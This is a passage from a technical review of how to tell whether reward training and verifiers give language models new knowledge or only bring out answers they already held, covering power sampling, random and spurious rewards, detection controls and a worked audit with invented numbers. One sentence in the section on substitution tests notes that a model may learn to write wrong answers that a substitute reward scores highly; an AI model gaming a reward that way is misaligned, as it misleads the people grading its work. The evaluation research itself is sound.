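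These results are good evidence of latent ability, because the sampler relies on the base model's own probabilities. A verifier that produces a similar gain on such problems may only have steered the model towards responses it already favoured. Gold answers slightly influenced the method, since Karan and Du picked the fourth power for its accuracy, but other powers above two worked about as well. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same sharpened distribution with a different algorithm and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on one procedure.

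The results differ on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied Karan and Du's method to newer models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On MATH-500, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training raised it to 84.4%. The method brought no consistent gain on AIME problems. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline, which Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. In Karan and Du's own tests, the method also beat low-temperature sampling by only 3 to 8 points on MATH-500.

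The sampler may also have caused part of the failure on AIME. Responses to these problems are long, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% with this sampler. The base model may therefore have had solutions that this sampler didn't reach.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but success on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

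Much of the gain depended on what the trained model chose, so the base model does not deserve 96% of the credit. The responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made around 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, success was only 14.7%.

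The opening word, however, is evidence of latent ability. The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with this word alone raised its success rate to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from reward training. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve these problems more often than its usual responses suggested.

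### Solutions beyond the base model's reach

The developers of ProRL reported in 2025 that prolonged reward training expands the set of problems a model can solve. But on Wu and colleagues' factual questions, the ProRL model lost more solvable questions than it gained. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three of four trained models kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of tries increased. The comparison stops at 16 tries, though, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The clearest example of a new ability still comes from the small model that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on symbol-rewriting rules.

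Better exploration during training may let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. *Guided-RLVR* adds a controller that promotes words such as "However" and "Since" at points where the model is uncertain how to continue. On three sets of competition problems, models trained this way always had the highest or joint-highest pass@128. They were compared with models given other forms of reward training, so the results don't establish that they went beyond their base models. The controller had also learnt from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may explain part of the improvement.

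Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of the gain comes from new reach. The study compares 20 reward-trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from, all of which could already reason at length. It divides each change in accuracy into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the change due to answering before the token budget runs out.
- *Reliability* is the change due to being right more often once finished.
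- *Reach* is the trained model's success on problems where the base model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong, minus the base model's success on problems that the trained model failed in the same way.

Leaving reach aside, accuracy is the share of tries that finish, $f$, times the share of finished tries that are correct, $r$. The change is therefore

$$\Delta(fr) = \underbrace{\Delta f \cdot r_{\text{trained}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}} \cdot \Delta r}_{\text{reliability}}$$

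Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its tries and gets 60% of those right, and the trained model finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 52%. Finishing more often accounts for 19.5 points of the gain, and getting more of the finished tries right accounts for 2.5.

At tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the changes Yang measured. More tokens often removed the base models' disadvantage. On problems where a trained model had done better at 4,000 tokens, the success rate at that limit was 68% for the trained models and 44% for the base models. With 64,000 tokens, the base models' rate rose to 80%. At the token limits used in training, the average gains on physics problems were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

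Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In 121 of them, Yang gave the base model 56 more tries, and it solved the problem in 87. Another 22 cases disappeared when Yang generated new samples, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3 real ones. Yang read the remaining 23 cases without further sampling and found 2 more real ones. Most of the apparent new abilities therefore came from small samples or strict grading. Two of the five real cases came from the later version of ProRL.

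To find out why reliability improved, Yang had a language model identify the step that made a trained model's solution succeed where the base model's had failed. Yang then had the base model's other samples checked for that step. All 26 decisive steps from problems the base model had sometimes solved appeared in those samples. In 17 cases, even the base model's wrong solutions contained the step but didn't carry it through. Language models did most of this reading, so some of the matches may be wrong.

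Reach is likely to be small because of how it is defined. If a base model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight tries unfinished, a gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems contributed about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those whose base model often ran out of tokens. When given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting all of these problems as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for the later ProRL model but leave it below 2 for most others. Prolonged training may therefore have added more than Yang's main figures show. To separate new ability from better use of the token budget, evaluators should give the base model at least as many tokens as the trained model had during training, and count its unfinished tries separately from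 its wrong ones.

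## How often the checks miss knowledge that is there

Researchers have to estimate how many answers a check misses, because nobody can list everything a model holds. One way is to train the model further and see whether it starts to answer questions that the new training didn't cover and on which the check had found nothing. If it does, the check may have missed answers that were there, but the training may instead have made the model better at guessing. The other way is to run the check on facts that researchers know were in the model's training data. This can also mislead, because the model may not have stored every fact it was trained on.

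### What reward training brings out

Yang and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer factual questions without reasoning, using a judge model's verdicts as rewards. Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 points on three of the four benchmarks, but not on SimpleQA. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model got right. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learnt to imitate reference answers. The exact-match reward went only to answers with the same wording as the reference.

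| Test set and training | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, before training | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| Exact-match reward | 32.1 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Judge's reward | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| PopQA, before training | 23.5 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| Judge's reward | 31.4 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
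| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Judge's reward | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Even a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved with training, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions, and a second training algorithm did about as well as the first. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the models before this training barely helped.

The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from each untrained model and measured accessibility by counting the hits, the answers that the judge accepted. They then took the test questions that a model had failed under greedy decoding and calculated the repair rate, the share that it answered correctly after training. On Natural Questions, the repair rate was 6–13% for questions with no hits, about 52% for those with 9–16 hits and about 84% for those with 65 or more. (A model can fail a question under greedy decoding even though most of its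 samples are correct, for example if several correct wordings split the probability.) TriviaQA results followed the same pattern.

The team also sorted the training questions by hits and trained separate models on subsets of equal size. Questions with no hits made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone recovered 83% of the full gain on average. Training on questions with 3–64 hits recovered 70%, and training on those with 65 or more recovered 31%. The average reward on the no-hit questions started near zero and rose steadily, so the models sometimes wrote correct answers to them. Even an answer with a constant 1% probability would appear at least once in the 40 tries per question about a third of the time.

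### Whether the repaired answers were already stored

Yang and colleagues infer that training made stored answers easier to reach, including some that had no hits. These answers were held out, so training can't have taught them to the models directly, but a model could start answering a no-hit question correctly for other reasons.

Some of the answers may have had a probability only slightly too low for 128 samples to detect. The model may still have held these answers, but "deeply suppressed" would be too strong a description of them. The trained models' lead shrank substantially as the number of samples per question rose to 256, which fits this explanation and suggests that the untrained models could also write many of the answers. However, this comparison uses totals, and the two versions of a model may have solved different questions. Measuring the gold answers' probabilities would be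 more conclusive.

The hit counts can also help to estimate how many no-hit questions are just below the limit. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a statistical method of this kind, a smoothed Good–Turing estimator, to the theorems that a model knows but hasn't yet mentioned. If many items have appeared only once or twice, there are probably many more that are about equally rare and haven't appeared at all. Let $F_j$ be the number of questions with exactly $j$ hits, and $t$ the number of further samples as a multiple of the original number. Without smoothing, the expected number of no-hit questions that get their first hit is

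$$U(t) = tF_1 - t^2F_2 + t^3F_3 - \dots$$

If 60 questions have one hit, 35 have two, 24 have three and 18 have four, then drawing 50% more samples should give a first hit on about 23 of the questions that had none. The estimate includes lucky guesses as well as stored answers.

Training may also have changed how the models phrased their answers. In a hand check of 55 pre-training answers that the judge had rejected, 11 were correct. A question will have no hits if the model always phrases a correct answer in a way the judge rejects, or always gives a year where the judge accepts only a full date. If training then changes the phrasing, the question counts as repaired. If this happened on one no-hit question in ten, it could account for the whole 6–13%. The true share is probably smaller, because 128 samples usually contain several phrasings, but the study doesn't measure it. Phrasing could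 also help to explain why the no-hit training questions were so useful, since learning how specific an answer should be helps with other questions too.

Two results in the table count against phrasing as the main explanation on Natural Questions. An exact-match reward should teach the dataset's phrasing most directly, but it raised accuracy by only 1–4 points, compared with 13–16 for the judge's reward. This evidence is limited because, as the researchers point out, the models earned the exact-match reward so rarely that they had little to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing an answer in the right form in every example, and it changed accuracy by between −0.7 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the right form while damaging recall, but the simpler explanation is that form accounts for a small part of the gain.

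On PopQA, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning achieved 73% to 96% of the gain from reward training. Much of the improvement there may therefore come from things a model can learn from reference answers, such as the right form or which answers are common.

Better guessing is harder to rule out, because test questions could share an answer with a training question. In the tests on invented biographies in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model that has learnt the possible answers, but not which person each one belongs to, scores 6.5%, which is close to the lower repair rates for no-hit questions. But those tests had the equivalent of about 16 equally likely answers per question, and most questions in Natural Questions probably have more.

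The failure on SimpleQA has more than one possible explanation. Yang and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards, because the models rarely answered these questions correctly during training. Sparse rewards can't be the whole reason, since models trained on the other datasets, where they earned rewards more often, didn't reliably improve on SimpleQA either. The models may lack most of these facts, as the researchers suggest, or training may have taught skills, such as guessing well, that help little on such hard questions.

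Repair rates rise steeply with the number of hits, which is good evidence that training mostly strengthened answers the models could already write. The evidence is weaker for the no-hit questions, because grading errors and guessing could explain much of their 6–13% repair rate. The study doesn't report a test of this, but evaluators could run one by asking the trained models about events after their original training data ended. If the models answered 5% of comparable questions correctly, guessing could account for roughly 40–80% of the no-hit repairs.

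### Why later training is an imperfect reference

Even if the model already held every repaired answer, the repair rates wouldn't give the sensitivity of the 128-sample check. Suppose a model fails 1,000 questions, 600 of which have at least one hit. Training repairs 300 of those 600 and 40 of the 400 with no hits. The check detected 300 of the 340 repaired answers, a sensitivity of 88% on that group. But the model still fails 660 questions, and it may hold the answers to some of those too.

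Training can leave rare correct answers behind. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of samples changes the model without containing a particular rare solution. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a sample is correct, $\tau$ the probability that it contains the rare correct solution, and $N$ the size of the group. The chance is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

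The first term is the probability that the rare solution doesn't appear in a group. The other two remove groups whose samples are all correct or all wrong, since these produce no update. With $\mu = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.01$ and groups of eight, a group has an 87% chance of producing an update without containing the rare solution. Such updates favour the more common solutions and can make the rare one less likely.

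A short factual answer usually has fewer alternatives than a mathematical solution, but Plyusov and colleagues also found losses in mazes with only one correct path. An estimate of what a model held also depends partly on how researchers trained it afterwards. When Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to problems that a model already solved often, Qwen2.5 7B's average mathematics score with 256 tries rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

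### Ontology terms: answers that are hard to guess

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on facts that avoid most problems with phrasing and guessing. They asked it for the identifiers of terms in two biomedical ontologies (standardised lists of concepts), such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. An identifier has only one correct form, and a model is very unlikely to guess seven digits. They drew 50 samples per term at a temperature of 1 and counted even one correct sample as a sign of latent knowledge.

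The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology and their identifiers. After 20 passes through the data, it had learnt 98.4% of the terms with a hit and 69.7% of those without. Terms with a hit took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4. Among the terms with a hit, those with at least 10% correct samples took 1.0 passes, compared with 3.4 for the rest. A hit remained the strongest predictor after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and identifiers occurred in medical papers and databases. But the training supplied the identifiers, so learning a no-hit term doesn't show that the model had already stored its identifier.

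In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. The model gave the correct identifier for 22 of these at some point during training. Almost all of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms with a hit, rather than the 338 without one. At any given stage, a term with a hit was about 14 times as likely to become correct as a comparable term without one, though the small sample makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from 4 to 43 times.

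If Yang and colleagues' lowest repair rate of 6% had applied here, about 20 of the 338 no-hit terms would have become correct. The difference suggests that guessing and phrasing contributed to the repairs on Natural Questions, but it could also come from the training method. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used supervised fine-tuning, which brought out few new answers on Natural Questions too. The result also doesn't show that 50 samples are enough to find everything the model knows, because they miss an answer that has a 1% probability on each try about 61% of the time.

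Fine-tuning also damaged existing knowledge. The model identified 43 Gene Ontology terms correctly at the start, but later got 24 of them wrong at some point. A model that fails a question after further training may therefore have held the answer before that training.

### Stored facts that questions could not reach

An older experiment with planted facts shows how badly a check can fail. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked for Meta. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies until the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

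When each person had one biography and the details always came in the same order, the models answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which came right after the name and had an accuracy of 33%. Larger models and different fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy was 96.6%.

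Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to help explain the difference. They ran biographies through the model and trained a linear classifier to predict each person's employer from the hidden states at several points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding details rather than to the person's name. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right before the text mentioned any of the details.

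A second kind of probe, which used only the person's name, succeeded and failed in much the same cases as the direct questions. An evaluator who used only these two checks would have found almost none of the employers that the first model had stored, but would have found nearly all of them by giving the model the start of the original biography.

Such complete failures are probably less common in models trained on web text, where many facts appear in several forms. Varied texts about other facts can also help a model recall facts it has seen in only one form. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of a second group of 100,000 people to the training data, accuracy on the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the first group's texts stayed the same. The risk is greatest for obscure facts that a model has seen in only one wording.

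### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a fact that researchers know was in the training data. A negative control is one that the model can't have stored, such as an invented fact or an event after its training data ended. Researchers can estimate a check's sensitivity from the share of positive controls it detects. Its false-positive rate is the share of negative controls it wrongly reports as known.

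Positive controls require access to the training data. *LMEnt* (2025) provides 12 models and their pretraining data, with every mention of an entity labeled. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts how often each fact occurs in the Wikipedia text used to train its models, but warns that related passages may allow educated guesses. Invented biographies can avoid this problem if no detail follows from any other, as in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), because a model then can't infer a detail it doesn't recall.

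A model may also fail to store a fact in its training data. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models seldom memorise text that appears only rarely in that data. A check that finds no knowledge of such a fact may therefore be correct, and counting that result as a miss would understate the check's sensitivity.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of control into the pretraining of models with one and eight billion parameters. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into ordinary web text, randomly assigning each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appeared 0 times are negative controls. They also trained twin models on the same web text without any insertions, which can be used to measure how often a model would get an answer right without having seen the inserted text.

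When a prompt contained a person's other biographical details, an eight-billion-parameter model could supply the missing one with nearly 100% accuracy for biographies that had appeared only 16 times in its training data. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. The model and its training data were the same in both cases, so the difference in prompts must have caused the additional misses.

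Other comparisons had similar results. For one set of Wikipedia passages, four insertions measurably raised the average token probability, but the model didn't reproduce more of the text verbatim until there were 16. In another test, the model had seen chats by users with particular personas and had to match users to personas, with ten options each time. It did little better than chance at choosing a user's persona, but was right up to 34% of the time when choosing the username that matched a persona. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as lower bounds on what the models memorised.

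They also found that the final model didn't remember texts they had inserted only during the first quarter of training. A good positive control therefore needs evidence that the model still holds the fact, as well as a record that the fact was in its training data.

Negative controls should be as easy to guess as the audited questions. *FictionalQA* (2025) offers a ready-made set of invented facts. But invented answers drawn at random from a list are harder to guess than real answers, which are often famous names. Events after the training cutoff are closer to real questions, as long as they weren't predictable. A twin model is better still, because researchers can ask it exactly the same questions.

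### Estimating sensitivity for deeply hidden answers

Once a check has been through both kinds of control, its results on the audited questions can be corrected. Let $d$ be its sensitivity, $g$ its false-positive rate, $s$ the share of audited answers that it detects and $h$ the share that the model actually holds. Then

$$s = h\,d + (1-h)\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{s-g}{d-g}$$

This is the earlier correction for guessing, but it doesn't assume that the check finds every answer the model holds. Suppose the check flags 30% of the audited answers as known and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The model then holds about 33% of the answers if the check's sensitivity is 80%, but about 71% if its sensitivity is 40%.

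A check's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which facts evaluators use to measure it. Positive controls tend to be well-known facts that the model has often seen, whereas the audited questions are ones that it failed by default. A check that draws 128 samples detects 99.9% of answers that have a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, 72% of those with a 1% chance, and only 12% of those with a 0.1% chance. If nine-tenths of the controls are at 5% and the rest at 0.1%, the measured sensitivity is 91%. If the audited answers have the opposite mix, the true sensitivity on them is 21%. Medical tests have the same problem when researchers evaluate them on severely ill patients and doctors then use them to detect early disease.

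Evaluators can reduce this error by reporting sensitivity separately for facts that appeared once, four times, 16 times and so on, as the *Hubble* models allow. They can also limit the positive controls to facts that the model fails to give by default but another check detects. For example, the model may correctly complete a sentence from the original source but get the direct question wrong. Evaluators can then measure the share of these facts that the check under test also finds, which is its sensitivity relative to the other check.

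Gekhman and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how often sampling misses an answer the model holds. Their probe picked a correct answer on 32.0% of questions when the gold answer was among the candidates, but on 23.7% when the candidates were just the 1,000 samples. If the probe is the reference, sampling missed about a quarter of the answers that the probe identified. Some of the probe's correct picks may have been luck, which would inflate this estimate, but the comparison also omits answers that both methods missed, which lowers it.

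The second error is difficult to remove, because an obscure fact that one check misses is often hard for the others to find too. Researchers could avoid this problem by hiding facts deliberately. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) starts with a small model that recalls every fact about 4,000 invented people, and then fine-tunes it on 500 new ones. If a model like this stops giving some of the old facts, evaluators can test which checks still find them. They would know that the model once held these facts, but would still have to rule out that fine-tuning had erased them.

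## Deciding what the verifier contributed

By this point, evaluators know whether the base model wrote each answer the system gained in any of its samples, and whether the model's own signals (its probability, P(True) or a probe) ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The right conclusion also depends on how developers used the verifier. In best-of-N, the verifier scores the audited answer itself, but in reward training it never scores that answer if the evaluators kept the audited questions out of the training set.

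| Gold answer in the base model's samples? | Ranked first by the model's own signals? | If best-of-N gained the answer | If reward training gained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A selector built from the model would have picked it too, so the verifier added no fact | Training made an answer that the model could already write and recognise its default |
| Yes | No | The verifier supplied real information about which candidate was right | Training strengthened a weak memory or improved the model's guessing |
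| No | Yes | The check drew too few samples, so treat this as "yes, yes" | Probably latent recall: training made a stored answer reachable |
| No | No | The check drew too few samples, so treat this as "yes, no" | No sign that the model held the answer, though the checks may have missed it |

Best-of-N can only return an answer that appears in one of its samples, so an answer it gained can't really belong in the last two rows. Evaluators can avoid putting one there by using the samples from the actual run.

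A verifier that picks out a correct sampled answer has supplied information if the model could not recognise that answer as correct, even though the model wrote it. In the earlier example of twenty equally likely firms, picking the right one takes about 4.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 20). This case may be common, since the probe in Gekhman and colleagues' study missed nearly half of the questions that a perfect verifier would have got right. But these tests can only show that the model failed to recognise an answer with the signals tested, and a better probe might move some answers up a row.

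### Replacing the verifier

The table classifies individual answers. A substitution test measures how much of the total gain remains when something with less information takes the verifier's place. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy without a verifier, $A_V$ the accuracy with it and $A_S$ the accuracy with the substitute. The share of the gain that the substitute reproduces is

$$\frac{A_S - A_0}{A_V - A_0}$$

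For best-of-N, every substitute should choose from the same samples as the verifier. A majority vote and the model's own probability take the least extra work. P(True) needs a second prompt, and a probe needs labelled answers to other questions. If accuracy is 20% without a verifier, 30% with one, 22% with a majority vote and 26% with a probe, the vote reproduces 20% of the verifier's 10-point gain and the probe reproduces 60%. Evaluators should also compare results question by question, because the probe and the verifier may succeed on different questions.

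A majority vote is a weak substitute for the verifier on the audited questions, because the model's ordinary answer to them was wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between could be either. If a vote fails to reproduce the gain, evaluators still need to try P(True) and a probe before crediting the verifier with outside knowledge.

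In reward training, the substitute's scores become the rewards. Evaluators should compute them with a frozen copy of the base model, since otherwise the substitute changes as the model trains. They also need to grade the final answers against the gold answers, because the model may learn to write wrong answers that the substitute scores highly.

An experiment can also keep the verifier but use only part of its output. Yang and colleagues tried this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers but doesn't make the wrong ones less likely. On Natural Questions, this achieved 40% of the gain from full reward training for Llama, 44% for Qwen and only 18% for OLMo. The gain therefore depends on how the training method uses the verdicts, as well as on the verdicts themselves.

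### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

The most extreme substitute is a reward that has nothing to do with correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training. After 300 steps, it had risen by these amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
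|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 | 83% |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 47% |

For this model and test, rewarding correct answers raised the score only two points more than rewarding agreement with the model's own majority vote. Shao and colleagues suggest that even rewarding wrong answers could guide the model, because many of those answers were close to the right ones and a response had to reach a readable final answer to earn anything. Random rewards don't provide this guidance.

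The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. It also depended on the test. On competition problems from 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On problems from 2025, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better than all the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

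Much of the gain on MATH-500 seems to come from the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model start its responses with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised accuracy by 15.0 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models they tried.

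*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting low scores for the untrained models. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. A substitution test should therefore include a new prompt with no training.

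### Competing explanations

GRPO, the training algorithm, compares each response's reward with the group average, so random rewards push every response up as often as down, and it is not obvious how they can have any consistent effect. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that clipping therefore favours habits the model already has, such as writing code.

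Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and training without clipping often improved accuracy. Shao and colleagues had found no such improvement in their main runs without clipping, although further runs rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

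$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models. The loss equals all the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards provide none on average. The formula may explain why a strong model loses less, but not why it gains.

A different explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the same study, only correct rewards brought steady gains on newly generated problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the related hypothesis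 that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Leaked problems can't explain every case in which random rewards raise accuracy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested saved versions of OLMo-2 7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. Near the end of the first training phase, which used mostly web text, the model's accuracy was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the second phase began, with more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. The gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended at 59.0–77.5%. The effect was also unstable across twelve saved versions from the second phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

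Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model, one from each phase, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so any difference between their gains must come from the models. On responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On responses written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7.

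In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no problems to solve in either case, so training can hardly have taught it any mathematics. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learnt to produce its answers more reliably.

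The effect of random rewards also depends on the training algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left accuracy flat with RLOO and REBEL, but could raise or lower it considerably with GRPO and a similar algorithm, PPO. On a simple choice problem unrelated to language, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start. Together, these studies suggest that the gains depend on the model's existing tendencies and how the algorithm amplifies them, but the mechanism is still in dispute.

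### Using random rewards in an audit

Random rewards are useful as a control because they contain no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove this formally. Let $R$ be the reward, $C$ whether the response is correct, $X$ the question and $H$ the training so far. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Any gain must then come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm. However, the proof also requires that nobody uses the correct answers to choose among runs or to decide when to stop. An evaluator who trains eight models with random rewards and reports the best one has let the correct answers back in. The average over all runs is the right figure to compare with the verifier's gain, and the spread should appear beside it.

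If random rewards reproduce most of the gain, the gain didn't depend on the verifier's judgement. If they don't, the verifier's judgement mattered, but the model may still have supplied the content. Late in OLMo-2's first training phase, for example, random rewards did little, but training with correct rewards could find and strengthen methods the model rarely used.

Evaluators should use the same algorithm and number of steps as in the real run, and test on questions that can't have leaked. They should repeat the test on a second model family before generalising. *Mirage or Method?* reports that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the model already does well on the task when given several tries.

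### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators test a model on 2,000 held-out factual questions before and after reward training. They find 130 questions that went from wrong to right and 20 that went from right to wrong, and fresh samples confirm these changes. They then run two checks on the base model for each of the 130 gained answers:

| | Ranked first | Not ranked first | Total |
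|---|---|---|---|
| In the base model's samples | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Not in the samples | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 65 | 130 |

The base model passed at least one check for 95 of the 130 answers, or 73%. This is not yet an estimate of how many answers were latent. The earlier correction for imperfect checks gives the number of latent answers $L$, where $d$ is the sensitivity of the two checks together and $g$ their false-positive rate:

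$$L = \frac{95 - 130g}{d - g}$$

Suppose tests on control facts give a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Then $L$ is (95 − 13)/0.7, or about 117. If the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is unchanged, $L$ is (95 − 13)/0.8, or about 103. The estimate falls because a more sensitive check misses fewer answers, so fewer have to be added back.

The formula can also show that an assumption is wrong. A sensitivity of 70% would give 137 latent answers out of 130, which is impossible. Unless the excess is due to chance, the true sensitivity or false-positive rate is higher than assumed. Even if both rates are right, a sample of 130 answers is small enough to leave $L$ uncertain. With a sensitivity of 80%, its 95% range runs from about 103 to all 130, and uncertainty about the two rates widens that range.

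Some of the 35 answers that passed neither check may still have been latent, although an evaluator would be most tempted to credit these to the training. If the checks' sensitivity is 80%, they missed a fifth of the 117 latent answers, or about 23 of the 35. If it is 90%, they missed only about 10. The correction cannot identify which of the 35 were latent.

Suppose the evaluators also repeat the training several times with substitute rewards. On average, the model gains 10 of the 130 answers with random rewards and 45 with majority-vote rewards. Most of the 130 answers were already in the model, but it still did not give about two-thirds of them when trained without the verifier's judgement. The verifier therefore made an important contribution, even though it supplied few, if any, of the facts.

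### Why more checks can mislead

Evaluators can always add another prompt or another probe, and count an answer as latent if it passes any of them. As with trying many wordings of a question, this finds more latent answers but also more lucky guesses. If the checks make independent errors, their combined rates are

$$d_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - d_i), \qquad g_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - g_i)$$

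Two checks with false-positive rates of 5% each have a combined rate of about 10%. Suppose their combined sensitivity is 80%, and the evaluators add more checks, each with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that only 65 of 130 gained answers are really latent:

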